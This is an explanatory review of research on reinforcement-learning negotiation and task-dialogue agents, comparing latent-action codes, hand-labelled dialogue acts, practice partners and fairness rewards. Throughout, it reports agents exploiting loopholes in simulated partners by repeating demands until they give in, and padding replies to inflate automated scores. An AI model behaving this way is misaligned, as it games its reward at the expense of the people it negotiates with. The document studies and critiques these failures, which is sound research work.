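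If failures count as zero, as in 2017, dividing each agent's reward by its agreement rate gives its average points per deal. The two imitation agents earned almost the same per deal, 6.4 and 6.5 points, but the latent-action agent closed fewer deals. After RL, the latent-action agent earned 8.4 points per deal and closed more than twice as many deals as before. More than half of its improvement therefore came from getting the simulated partner to agree.

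### The loophole in the simulated partner

The word-by-word agent needed only five messages because it exploited a weakness in its partner. Zhao and colleagues report that it kept demanding "hat" and "ball" until the partner agreed.

In one published dialogue, the pool was four books, a hat and a ball. The hat was worth 7 points to the agent and 6 to the partner. The ball was worth 3 to the agent, and each book was worth 1 to the partner. The partner opened by offering the hat and two books, and the agent answered "I need the hat and ball." The partner offered the hat and one book, and the agent repeated its sentence. The partner then wrote that it had to have the hat. The agent sent the same sentence a third time, and the partner said "Okay". The agent scored 10 points and the partner scored 4.

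A person who needed the hat would not have offered it twice, and probably would not have given it up after hearing the same demand again. But the partner is a model trained to imitate human dialogues, most of which end in agreement after a few turns in this game. It may therefore become more likely to agree the longer the other agent insists, regardless of what the deal is worth to it.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the latent-action agent learned new strategies "instead of exploiting local loopholes". They report that it asked about preferences, requested different offers and insisted on key objects. Its 202 distinct responses show that it kept a varied vocabulary, but they don't show that it stopped wearing its partner down.

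Both dialogues the researchers published for this agent follow the same pattern as the word-by-word agent's. In one, the agent asks for the hat and the balls, and the partner refuses, saying it needs the hat and the books. The agent repeats its demand in slightly different words, and the partner accepts. In the other, the agent asks for the books and the ball, the partner asks for the books and the hats, and the agent restates its first demand and gets it. The agent scores 10 points both times. Two dialogues are a small sample, but the researchers chose them as examples.

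Freezing the decoder could not have prevented this, because RL still raises the probability of whatever choice scores well against the simulated partner, and insisting did. No people negotiated with these agents, so the 87% agreement rate is weak evidence of how often a person would have accepted. The 2017 RL agent had closed far fewer deals with people than with its simulated partner.

The evidence on language is stronger, and a second task in the same paper adds to it. MultiWOZ is a collection of dialogues in which customers book hotels, trains and restaurants. Zhao and colleagues rewarded agents for giving customers the information they had asked for, and took the customers' messages from the recorded dialogues. Both kinds of agent reached a success rate of about 79%, but the word-by-word agent did so by stringing together train numbers, days and places to raise its automated score. Its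 perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11, compared with a rise from 4.05 to 5.22 for the latent-action agent. BLEU scores against the human replies fell for both agents, from 18.9 to 1.4 for the word-by-word agent and from 19.1 to 12.8 for the latent-action agent.

### What the codes stand for

A designer who wants to control an agent through its codes has to know what they mean. Yarats and Lewis learned a separate set of codes for every pool of items, so a code has no fixed meaning from one pool to the next. Codes and moves also don't match one to one. In their samples for two books, a hat and two balls, two of the five codes shown both produce requests for the books and one ball. To block a certain demand, a designer would have to find every code that can express it, for each pool.

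The codes of Zhao and colleagues are even harder to interpret, because each move is a combination of 10 values. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020), in *LAVA*, questioned whether these codes represent moves at all. The network chooses each code based on the dialogue so far, so the code might describe the situation rather than the reply.

To check, Lubis and colleagues retrained the model on MultiWOZ, where people have labelled each reply with its topic, such as hotels or trains, and its action, such as offering to book. They scored how tightly codes with the same label clustered together, with higher scores for tighter clusters. RL raised the topic score from 93 to 121 but lowered the action score from 23.3 to 17.5, so the codes now distinguished topics better but actions less well.

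To fix this, they first learned codes from the replies alone, by training a network to compress and reconstruct each reply, and then kept the agent's codes close to these. With this change, RL raised the score for actions from 25.3 to 41.8, and the agent's success rate reached 83%, compared with 78% for their rerun of the earlier model. Even so, they describe the lack of interpretability and controllability as a major challenge for this family of models.

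Such codes would also be a poor tool for checking honesty, which none of these papers measured. A player may write "I need the hat" whether the hat is worth 7 points to them or nothing. If partners respond the same way in both cases, a code learned from what follows the message isn't trained to distinguish the true statement from the false one.

More recent work still freezes the word generator but has moved away from codes for whole moves. In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) added 128 codes to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles text and images, and applied RL only to the choice of code. Their agents did about 4% better on average than agents trained with ordinary word-level RL. However, the tasks were role-play and personalised chat, and a language model judged the results.

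Li and colleagues use one code for each token (a word or part of a word), and their replies average about 200 tokens. During RL, the agent chooses among 128 codes at each step instead of about 152,000 tokens, but it still makes one choice per token. A code for a single token cannot stand for an offer or a refusal, so a designer could not use it to see what an agent is about to propose. Human-readable dialogue acts would show this, but someone has to define them first.

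## Labelled dialogue acts, 2018

He et al. defined a short list of dialogue acts by hand, such as propose and counter, and trained an agent to choose an act before writing the message. After the agent was trained for reward, its messages stayed readable, but it refused to compromise, and most of its negotiations with people ended without a deal. People responded much better to an agent that imitated human acts and followed hand-written rules for making concessions.

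### Haggling over real advertisements

Players of Deal or No Deal have little to discuss except their offers, so He and colleagues also collected a richer set of dialogues, CraigslistBargain. They took 1,402 advertisements from the classified ads website Craigslist, for items ranging from phones to apartments. Pairs of Mechanical Turk workers played buyer and seller. Both saw the advertisement and its listing price, and the buyer also received a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of that price. Either player could make a formal offer, which the other could accept or reject, and either could quit.

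The 6,682 dialogues average 9.2 turns, with about twice as many words per turn as Deal or No Deal. The researchers encouraged workers to embellish the item and to bargain over extras such as delivery. One buyer pleaded for a lower price on behalf of a very sick mother. The workers were not really buying or selling anything, so presumably they invented most details that were not in the advertisement, and an agent that imitates them learns from those inventions. *FishBargain* (2025), which describes a selling agent for the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, uses real conversations between buyers and sellers instead.

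### One message through the three stages

In one CraigslistBargain dialogue, two people haggled over a ten-year-old 70-inch television with a listing price of $275. The buyer's target was $192. After some greetings and a question about scratches, the buyer called the price a little high and asked, "How about 150?" If the agent had been the seller, it would have handled this message in three stages:

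1. The parser turns the message into an act. It checks an ordered list of hand-written rules and uses the first that matches. A message with "hello" in it is a greet, for example, and the first price anyone mentions is a propose. The number 150 has no dollar sign, so the parser checks whether the words around it also appear next to prices in the training data. The result is propose(150).
2. The manager chooses the next act. It is a neural network that sees the acts so far (greet, greet, inquire, inform, propose) but not the words. The human seller's choice at this point was counter(245). The manager puts prices on a scale from the seller's lowest acceptable price, set at 70% of the listing price, to the full listing price, so $245 becomes 0.64.
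3. The generator finds the words. It searches the human dialogues for counter-offers that answered a proposal, and ranks them by how closely the proposal resembled this buyer's message. It then picks one of the best matches and fills in the price. A stored message such as "I can't go that low, but how about [price]?" (an invented example) would become an offer of $245.

The acts omit terms such as delivery. The human seller offered $245 with free delivery, and the buyer countered with $225, also with delivery. The manager would receive only counter(245) and counter(225), so it could accept the lower price without accounting for delivery. In another dialogue about the same television, shown on Stanford NLP's project page *CoCoA Collaborative Communicating Agents*, the players settled on $260 with a DVD player and a couple of movies included, extras that the scoring also ignores.

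The act *inform* shows that the agent is answering a question, but not what the answer is. The generator takes the answer from something a person wrote, often about a different item. In an example from *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a person asks how much an apartment's utilities cost per month, and the agent replies "yes they are".

This also limits what the acts can show about honesty. If a buyer asks whether a phone has scratches, the generator may retrieve a denial that was true of some other phone. The act would be labelled "inform" whether the denial was true or false for this one.

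### Three rewards

The manager first learns to imitate the acts in the human dialogues. He and colleagues then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning, each for 5,000 dialogues against a frozen imitation model. The parser and generator did not change. Each copy had one of three rewards:

- **Utility** is the agent's own gain.
- **Fairness** is higher the smaller the difference between the two sides' gains.
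- **Length** is the number of messages, so the agent gains by keeping the conversation going.

In all three cases, a negotiation that ended without a deal earned −1. For comparison, the researchers trained word-by-word agents with the same rewards.

In CraigslistBargain, the buyer's utility depends on the price $p$, the buyer's target $B$ and the midpoint $M$ between the target and the listing price:

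$$u_{\text{buyer}}(p) = \frac{M - p}{M - B}, \qquad u_{\text{seller}}(p) = -u_{\text{buyer}}(p)$$

For the television, $M$ is $233.50. The final price of $225 was therefore worth about 0.2 to the buyer and −0.2 to the seller. A buyer who reached the target would score 1, and one who paid the full listing price would score −1, the same score as for no deal.

These numbers show when stubbornness pays. Suppose a buyer can always get the midpoint price, which is worth 0, but demands the target price instead. If the seller gives in with probability $q$ and otherwise walks away, the demand is worth

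$$q \times 1 + (1 - q) \times (-1) = 2q - 1$$

The demand is better than the midpoint whenever the seller accepts it more than half the time. The frozen imitation model tended to accept demands, which favoured insisting on them.

### How people rated the agents

He et al. put all nine agents online and randomly paired Mechanical Turk workers with an agent or another worker. After each chat, the workers rated their partner from 1 to 5 on how well it had shown reasonable human behavior.

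| Agent | Craigslist: rating | Craigslist: agreement rate | Craigslist: utility | Deal or No Deal: rating | Deal or No Deal: agreement rate | Deal or No Deal: points, agent and partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 0.91 | −0.07 | 4.6 | 0.78 | 5.5 and 5.3 |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 0.75 | −0.32 | 3.8 | 0.70 | 4.7 and 5.0 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 5.2 and 5.0 |
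| Imitation, acts + rules | 3.6 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 4.2 | 0.72 | 5.2 and 5.2 |
| Utility reward, words | 1.7 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 0.33 | 2.9 and 1.8 |
| Utility reward, acts | 2.8 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 2.8 | 0.38 | 3.3 and 2.3 |
| Fairness reward, words | 1.8 | 0.75 | −0.62 | 3.2 | 0.79 | 5.7 and 5.9 |
| Fairness reward, acts | 3.0 | 0.68 | −0.28 | 3.5 | 0.77 | 4.2 and 5.4 |
| Length reward, words | 1.9 | 0.85 | −0.79 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 3.4 and 2.9 |
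| Length reward, acts | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 2.5 | 0.54 | 2.5 and 3.1 |

Training for utility lowered the ratings of the word-by-word agents from 3.0 to 1.7 on CraigslistBargain and from 3.8 to 1.7 on Deal or No Deal. The ratings of the agents that used dialogue acts fell less, from 3.3 to 2.8 on CraigslistBargain and from 3.2 to 2.8 on Deal or No Deal. On CraigslistBargain, three sentences made up 81.6% of the messages from the word-by-word agent trained for utility, which usually opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The word-by-word agent trained for length answered "Hi how are you?" with "i am." The agents that used dialogue acts wrote more varied messages.

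But acts did not prevent walkaways. The utility agent with acts had an agreement rate of 0.22 on CraigslistBargain and 0.38 on Deal or No Deal, compared with 0.31 and 0.33 for the agent with words. He and colleagues report that the act agent learned to insist on its offer and "refuse to budge", which frustrated many people.

### What the stubbornness cost

On Deal or No Deal, training for points lowered the agents' average scores with people, from 4.7 to 2.9 for the word-by-word agent and from 5.2 to 3.3 for the dialogue-act agent. The word-by-word agent trained with the fairness reward averaged 5.7, the highest score of any agent. It mostly made reasonable offers, which people accepted at once.

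On CraigslistBargain, the utility agents appear to do better, with a perfect average of 1.00. But this average must leave out failed negotiations, since most of these agents' dialogues ended without a deal. If each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, the averages are:

$$\text{Utility reward, acts: } 0.22 \times 1.00 - 0.78 = -0.56$$

$$\text{Imitation, acts: } 0.84 \times 0.06 - 0.16 \approx -0.11$$

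$$\text{Imitation, acts + rules: } 0.75 \times 0.23 - 0.25 \approx -0.08$$

By its own training reward, the utility agent did far worse with people than the imitation agent it started from. The result depends on the penalty for a failed negotiation. If a failure counts as 0, the same as a deal at the midpoint, the utility agent averages 0.22 and the agent with rules 0.17. The agent with rules scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.09. A seller with other buyers waiting might therefore prefer the stubborn utility agent, but one who must sell soon should not.

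The other two rewards show how unreliable this kind of training was. He et al. conclude that the act agents optimized their rewards while remaining reasonably human-like. To check this, the table below compares each imitation agent with the agent trained to maximize the reward in that row. On the fairness scale, 0 means the two sides did equally well.

| Reward | Craigslist, words | Craigslist, acts | Deal or No Deal, words | Deal or No Deal, acts |
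|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility or points | −0.32 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 4.7 → 2.9 | 5.2 → 3.3 |
| Fairness | −0.64 → −1.24 | −0.12 → −0.56 | −0.3 → −0.2 | −0.2 → −1.2 |
| Length (turns) | 7.8 → 13.8 | 14.0 → 11.8 | 5.0 → 9.2 | 7.0 → 11.0 |

With acts, reward training improved the intended result in only two of the six cases, and one of those is the utility figure that leaves out failures. Both act agents with the fairness reward reached less equal deals with people than the imitation agent did. (The fairness figures seem to come from average scores, so deals that were lopsided in opposite directions would cancel out.)

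The length reward also led to stubbornness. In one chat, the act agent with this reward was buying a Fitbit listed at $60. It asked for $36 three times in different words while the seller came down to $50. The agent then made a formal offer of $36, which failed. Each message was polite and grammatical. Refusing to settle makes a conversation longer, so an agent can learn to hold out even when its reward doesn't depend on price.

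Verma and colleagues later tested the utility agent as a seller against five simulated buyers, with 200 negotiations each, and its success depended on the buyer. It sold at the full listing price every time to the two buyers trained for fairness and length. It reached a deal in 1% of negotiations with a buyer that always split the difference, and in none with a buyer that moved only a quarter of the way.

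Reward training on acts need not lower agreement this much. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, trained a small model to choose among 11 acts for a buyer and had ChatGPT write the words. Reward training raised the buyer's average gain from 0.23 to 0.34, where 1 is the buyer's target price and a failed negotiation counts as 0. The deal rate fell only from 66% to 61%. ChatGPT also played the seller, so this does not show how people would have responded.

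### How fair was the comparison?

The word-by-word agents in the 2018 test did not use the 2017 system's rollouts or the imitation updates that Lewis et al. had mixed into reward training. He et al. left both out to treat the two kinds of agent alike, since the act agents had neither. But the act agents needed the imitation updates less, because reward training could not change their sentences.

The omission probably made a large difference. On Deal or No Deal, the 2017 agent with reward training but no rollouts reached agreement with people 67.3% of the time and averaged 4.3 points. The 2018 version reached agreement 33% of the time and averaged 2.9 points. The imitation agents averaged 4.7 points in both studies, so a difference in human opponents is unlikely to explain the gap, although other training details may have differed. The 2017 agent also did better than the 2018 act agent with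 the same goal, which reached agreement 38% of the time and averaged 3.3 points, so these results don't show that acts are a better safeguard than regular imitation updates.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the acts. The act agents retrieved sentences that people had written, whereas the other agents composed their own word by word. A retrieval system can hardly produce "good condition condition" unless a person wrote it. An agent that used reward to choose among stored human sentences, with no labels, would have separated the effect of the acts from that of retrieval, but He and colleagues did not test one.

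Retrieval also doesn't guarantee a sensible conversation. In a study by Verma and colleagues, 16 people negotiated with the utility agent and rated it 3.56 out of 5 for fluency but only 2.47 for coherence and 2.13 for human-likeness. The Register's *Those Stanford whiz kids have done it again* (2018) presented the system as a way to avoid the gibberish of Facebook's bots. The system largely avoided gibberish, but its replies could still fail to answer the question.

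Without reward training, using dialogue acts did not clearly make the agents seem more human. On CraigslistBargain, the imitation agent that used acts scored 3.3 for human-likeness and the one that used words scored 3.0, but He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. On Deal or No Deal, the agent that used words scored higher, 3.8 to 3.2. That game's language is simple enough for a word-by-word model to imitate well, and the agent that used acts was harder to persuade.

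In one scenario from the published dialogues, an agent and a person divided two books, a hat and two balls. Each book was worth 4 points to the agent, the hat 2 and the balls nothing. The person valued each book at 3 points, each ball at 2 and the hat at nothing. The word-by-word agent first asked for the books and the hat. The person replied "i need a hat and a book" and offered the agent a book and a ball, and the agent said "ok". The person got the hat, which only the agent valued, and the agent scored 4 points to the person's 5.

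The act agent began with the same demand. When the person asked for the hat and one book, the agent repeated that it needed the hat and both books. The person gave in, and the agent scored 10 to the person's 4. Using dialogue acts made this agent a stronger negotiator than the word-by-word agent, though perhaps a less agreeable one.

### Concessions written by hand

The agent with the best ratings on both tasks learned only which kind of act to use next, and hand-written rules filled in details such as the price. On CraigslistBargain, the agent counter-offers at the midpoint between the two sides' current prices and rejects any offer worse than its limit. If the television's seller starts at $275 and the buyer proposes $150, the agent asks for $212.50.

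On Deal or No Deal, the rules use an estimate of what each object is worth to the partner. When the players disagree, the agent gives up the object with the lowest value of

$$\text{value to the agent} - \text{estimated value to the partner}$$

and takes something it thinks is worthless to the partner. In the scenario above, an agent with accurate estimates would get 1 for a book, 2 for the hat and −2 for a ball. It would therefore give up a ball and take the hat, which would have avoided the word-by-word agent's mistake.

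Compared with imitated acts alone, the rules raised the rating from 3.2 to 4.2 on Deal or No Deal and the agreement rate from 0.67 to 0.72. On CraigslistBargain, the agent got better prices, with utility rising from 0.06 to 0.23, and its rating rose from 3.3 to 3.6, but the agreement rate fell from 0.84 to 0.75.

He et al. credit the principle that a small compromise is better than sticking to one price. This is plausible, but the agent with rules also used a simpler model to choose its acts, so the rules were not the only change. Because that agent was not trained for reward, the experiment shows that rules can improve an imitation agent, but not that they can restrain one trained for reward. Researchers could test that by using reward to train the agent's choice of act while the rules still set the price.

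The content of the rules also matters. In *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020) combined imitated acts with a rule that accepted only deals meeting 70% of the agent's target. This agent reached a deal in 0.9% of its negotiations with a mix of simulated partners. After reward training, an agent with the same set of acts reached a deal in 47%. Here the hand-written rule caused the stubbornness, and reward training reduced it.

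Splitting the difference has a weakness of its own, which is that a partner can exploit it by opening low. If the television's buyer proposes $120 instead of $150, the seller's reply drops from $212.50 to $197.50. Some recent systems set prices by a schedule instead. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, build on the 2018 design for brokers who hire trucking companies. A formula sets every price, and a language model, if the system uses one, only writes the messages. The broker's offer in round $t$ of $T$ is

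$$\text{offer}(t) = r_{\min} + \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}(r_{\text{target}} - r_{\min}), \qquad \beta = \frac{3}{\text{spread in \%}}$$

$r_{\min}$ is the lowest rate, $r_{\text{target}}$ is the most the broker plans to pay, and the spread is the gap between them as a percentage of $r_{\min}$. Suppose the lowest rate is $2,000. If the target is $2,120, the spread is 6%, and by the halfway point the broker has moved only a quarter of the way to the target, to $2,030. If the target is $2,020, the spread is 1%, and by the same point the broker has moved almost 80% of the way, to about $2,016. The broker therefore concedes more slowly when there is more money to save. If the target changes during a negotiation, another rule prevents the broker from withdrawing an offer it has already made.

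In simulations, this system got about the same savings and agreement rates as a language model that chose its own prices. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger benefit from having a fixed procedure set the buyer's offers and a language model only put them into words. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 26.67% to 88.88%.

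## The practice partner as the source of hard bargaining, 2021 to 2023

Reward training still produced agents that insisted until people walked away, even when the agents' moves were labelled. He et al. suspected that the practice partner was the cause, as Lewis et al. had a year earlier. In both cases the partner was an imitation model, and it gave in where a person would have left. Later researchers tested this explanation by changing the partner or the data it learned from. In the clearest result, an agent that practised against a stubborn partner lost about half as many deals with people as one that practised against an imitation model.

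### Why an imitation model gives in

Chawla and colleagues illustrate the problem with a negotiation between an agent trained to maximize its own points, as in 2017, and an imitation model. The pool held two books, a hat and three balls. For the agent, each book was worth 1 point, the hat 2 and each ball 2. For the imitation model, the hat was worth 7 points, each ball 1 and the books nothing.

The agent asked for the balls, the hat and a book. The partner offered the balls and one book. The agent replied "i will take the balls and hat", and the partner said "deal".

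| What the agent gets | Agent scores | Partner scores |
|---|---|---|
| Opening demand: the balls, the hat and one book | 9 | 0 |
| Partner's offer: the balls and one book | 7 | 7 |
| Final deal: the balls and the hat | 8 | 0 |
| Not proposed: the balls and both books | 8 | 7 |

The partner accepted a deal worth nothing to it instead of one worth 7 points, and the agent gained one point. The agent could have got the same 8 points by asking for both books instead of the hat. It had no reason to learn to do so, because its reward ignored the partner's points and the partner accepted the worse deal.

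The human dialogues gave the imitation model few examples from which to learn when people leave without a deal. Most ended in agreement, and workers could leave only after 10 turns, more than the average dialogue had. Until then, a worker with a stubborn partner could only keep talking or give in.

The data probably also contain few players who make the same demand five times running, since most people concede a little when they meet resistance. An agent that repeats its demand this way puts the imitation model in a situation that is rare in its training data. The model then produces what usually comes at that point in a conversation, which is "deal".

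Reward training makes matters worse because it teaches the agent to exploit the partner's mistakes. A model that predicts people well on average can therefore be a poor practice partner. Suppose a simulated partner responds as people would to 19 of 20 possible demands but always gives in to the twentieth. An agent that practises against it will learn to make the twentieth demand every time, and the partner's responses will then always be wrong.

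Some of these mistakes come from chance rather than the data. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained 50 agents on a game of describing and picking out pictures, changing only the random starting point. The agents often disagreed about the same picture, and they tended to do slightly better with their training partner. An agent trained with a single frozen partner can also learn that partner's quirks.

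Chawla and colleagues also had two copies of the reward-trained agent negotiate with each other. In their example, one copy valued the hats most and the other valued the balls most, so both could have scored 6 points, leaving a book worth 2 points to either. But both kept demanding the book and something more until they reached the turn limit and scored nothing.

### Passive agents and agents that badger

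In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021), Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues tried to improve the practice partner. Their agents play Deal or No Deal by exchanging dialogue acts such as propose and insist instead of sentences. Since the agents use no English that training could degrade, any change in their behavior during training is a change in how they bargain.

Agents trained only by imitation were passive, and agents trained on reward badgered their partners. Kwon and colleagues also tried alternating imitation and reward updates, as Lewis and colleagues had done to protect their agents' English, but this made the agents passive again, like the negotiators in the human data.

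One scenario shows how differently the agents behaved. The pool was a book, three hats and a ball. The agent valued the book at 3 points, each hat at 1 and the ball at 4. Its partner valued the book at 3, each hat at 2 and the ball at 1.

| Training | What the agent did | Agent scores | Partner scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Demanded everything eight times in a row | 0 | 0 |
| Reward and imitation, alternating | Asked for the book and the ball, which the partner accepted at once | 7 | 6 |
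| Reward, with the repaired partner | Asked for the book, the ball and one hat, then for two hats | 9 | 2 |

The partner did not give in to the first agent. It made the same counter-offer nine times, a deal that would have given the agent 5 points and the partner 7. The agent had learned to insist and kept doing so even when it did not work.

Lowe and colleagues had studied several schedules for mixing imitation with practice, and their reasoning helps to explain why alternation disappoints here. They treat the human data and the reward as two constraints on the same target, so an agent that satisfies both should do better than one that satisfies only one. This works in their cooperative games, where they assume that speaking as people do earns a high reward. In bargaining, the data include people who settled for much less than they could have had, and each imitation update pulls the agent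 back towards those people's decisions as well as their language.

Still, the supposedly passive agent reached the deal an outsider might like best. The two sides together earned 13 points, compared with 11 in the bottom row, and neither did badly.

### Repairing the partner with an expert's answers

The method that Kwon and colleagues propose keeps reward training but stops treating the partner as finished. It works as follows:

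1. Train the partner by imitation on the existing dialogues.
2. Have the agent practise against it for reward, and give every dialogue a novelty score.
3. Pick the 500 most novel dialogues and send them to an expert, who answers the agent in the partner's place.
4. Add the expert's answers to the dataset and retrain the partner on it.
5. Continue training the agent against the new partner, and repeat.

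The novelty score for dialogue $n$ is

$$s_n = \min_{x_t \in X^A} \log p_B(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, c)$$

where $X^A$ is the set of acts the agent sent, $c$ is the context (the items and their values), and $p_B$ is the probability that the partner's own model gives to each act. The lower the score, the more novel the dialogue.

Taking the minimum picks out dialogues with one very surprising move. In an invented example, the partner assigns probabilities of 50%, 50% and 1% to the agent's three acts in one dialogue, and 40% to each of the agent's ten acts in another. The scores are −4.6 and −0.9, so the first dialogue goes to the expert. Adding up the logarithms would rank the second as more novel because it is longer.

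The idea is that the partner's replies are least reliable when the agent makes unusual moves. If the agent finds an odd move that the partner handles badly, dialogues with that move get low scores and the expert shows the partner how to respond. But a partner can also give in to an ordinary demand. In the dialogue from Chawla and colleagues, the agent asked for the balls and the hat, as people often do, and the mistake was in the partner's reply. A score based on how unusual the agent's moves are might well miss this mistake.

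Kwon and colleagues tested their agents with a simulated partner and in a study with 101 people. In both settings, the agents earned more points and reached more Pareto-optimal deals than agents trained by imitation, by reinforcement learning, or by alternating the two. They measure self-interest by an agent's advantage, which is its points minus its partner's. The scale on their plot of advantage reaches 4 points for the simulated partner but runs from −2 to about 0 for people. Any lead the agents had in simulation seems to have mostly disappeared against people.

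The expert was also a model, trained on better data. The experiment therefore shows that an agent improves when its partner learns from a better negotiator, but not how well the method would work with human experts, who get tired when they have to answer 500 strange dialogues at a time. The method's practical value is also unclear, because a designer who already has a good expert model could simply deploy it.

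Kwon and colleagues want agents that pursue their own interests and can also compromise, which they define as finding Pareto-optimal deals. The second requirement adds less than it appears to, because in the scenario above any deal that gives the agent the book and the ball is Pareto-optimal, no matter how many hats it also takes, even if it takes everything. The agent in the bottom row raised its demand after its partner objected and still met both requirements.

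### Rewards that count the other side

A designer can also change the agent's reward instead of its partner. Kwon and colleagues tried rewarding agents for Pareto-optimal deals as well as points, but these agents did worse than those trained with the repaired partner. One possible reason is that a one-sided deal can still count as Pareto-optimal. If the simulated partner gives in to a demand for everything, the agent gets both its 10 points and the reward for Pareto-optimality.

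A stricter version had worked in an earlier experiment. In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained agents to negotiate over six clauses of a contract. Each clause helped or harmed each side by a private amount, and an offer was a string of six bits marking which clauses to include. Selfish agents earned their own points, while prosocial agents earned theirs only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and left both sides with a positive score, and otherwise lost half a point. Requiring positive scores rules out deals in which one side takes everything.

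The researchers had 38 colleagues play three rounds against each agent and rewarded them for every game in which they outscored it. The scores below are shares of the maximum, and failed negotiations seem to count as zero. The last column is the share of all games that ended in an optimal deal, divided by the agreement rate.

| Agent's reward | Practised against | Agreement rate | Agent's score | Person's score | Agreed deals that were optimal |
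|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 73.8% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 82% |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 82% |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 72% |

The prosocial agents reached agreement far more often and gave up very little of their own score. But they had mainly learned to concede, and their deals were no more likely to be optimal, even though the agents were rewarded for optimality.

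Sunder and colleagues also trained an agent to choose among these four for each offer, and rewarded it for the two sides' combined points. It learned to use the same routine with every opponent, starting selfishly and becoming more generous. This is roughly the kind of concession schedule that other designers write by hand. The agent reached agreement with people 88.3% of the time, and the two sides scored almost the same.

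Chawla and colleagues took their reward from economics. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 to describe people who care about fairness as well as their own gain:

$$U = \begin{cases} x - a\,(y - x) & \text{if the player is behind } (y > x) \\ x - b\,(x - y) & \text{if the player is level or ahead} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is a player's own points and $y$ is the other player's. The weight $a$ sets how much the player dislikes being behind, and $b$ sets how much the player dislikes being ahead. With both at 0, the player is selfish. Chawla and colleagues set both to 0.75 for their fair agents, which gives the following rewards in the scenario with the hat worth 7 points to the partner:

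| Outcome | Agent, partner | Selfish reward | Fair reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and hat to the agent | 8, 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Balls and one book | 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Balls and both books | 8, 7 | 8 | 7.25 |
| Both books only | 2, 10 | 2 | −4 |
| No deal | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the fair reward is $8 - 0.75 \times 8 = 2$. A fair agent therefore does much better by accepting its partner's offer than by taking the hat, even if the partner would let it. It does best with the trade that the selfish agent missed.

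This reward ranks failing to agree above the outcome in the fourth row, so a fair agent has reason to hold out against a partner who wants nearly everything. It differs from the fairness reward that He and colleagues used in 2018, which depended only on the gap in points between the two sides. Under that reward, a deal worth 2 points to each side is as good as one worth 7 to each.

### Two rewards and three partners

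Chawla and colleagues compared the effects of changing an agent's reward and changing its practice partner. They first trained an imitation model, as in 2017, and then trained two agents against a frozen copy of it, one with the selfish reward and one with the fair reward. They then froze each of these agents and used it as the practice partner for two more, again one selfish and one fair. Both sides scored zero if a practice dialogue reached 20 messages, so an agent with a stubborn partner could learn that refusing to compromise scores zero.

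Each of the six agents then negotiated with 90 to 103 people, and nobody took part twice. In the table, a walkaway counts as zero points.

| Agent's reward | Practised against | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | Walkaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
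| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |

Among the selfish agents, the one that had practised against the most stubborn partner was the easiest to reach a deal with, while the one that had practised against a fair agent had the most walkaways. In simulation, selfish agents of this kind exploited fair ones, so the agent probably learned from its fair partner that hard bargaining works, as agents did when they practised against the imitation model.

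When the selfish agent's practice partner was also selfish instead of an imitation model, joint points rose by 1.81, and about 1.5 of those went to the people the agent negotiated with. Roughly 70% of the rise came from fewer walkaways and the rest from better deals. On completed deals, the agent's average fell from 6.96 to 6.54, while the person's rose from 5.86 to 6.85.

The evidence for the drop in walkaways is moderate. The rates correspond to 19 walkaways in 96 conversations and 10 in 103, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. The evidence for a difference across all three selfish agents is somewhat stronger. The six agents did not differ significantly in the points they scored for themselves, so the study does not show that any of these changes earns more for the agent's user.

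Chawla and colleagues conclude that the selfish agent that practised against a selfish partner performed best. The evidence for preferring it to the fair agents seems weak. Its joint points were only 0.18 higher than the best fair agent's, well within the margin of error, and people walked away from it somewhat more often. People also reported more satisfaction with the fair agents and liked them better, although this selfish agent came close. Changing the reward was also the simpler remedy, because it worked whichever partner the agent practised against.

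Sunder and colleagues had found almost no benefit from practising against a selfish partner. Their selfish agent that practised against another selfish agent reached agreement with people 73.8% of the time, compared with 72.3% for their other selfish agent. But both sides learned at once in their experiment, and when two selfish agents practised together, one usually ended up conceding to the other. In the later study, the partner's behaviour was fixed, so the agent had to learn to concede.

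Chawla and colleagues tried having an agent practise against many kinds of partner, but training became unstable when the partner kept changing. They suggest that the dialogues may be too short for the agent to work out what kind of partner it has.

### What the walkaway figures leave out

The walkaway rates are not comparable with the 2017 agreement rates. In nearly 30% of the conversations, the person and the agent entered different deals, usually because one of them made a mistake. Chawla and colleagues worked out the intended deal by hand, or discarded the conversation if they could not. The 2017 figures count mismatches as failures, so this difference must account for part of the apparent improvement since then.

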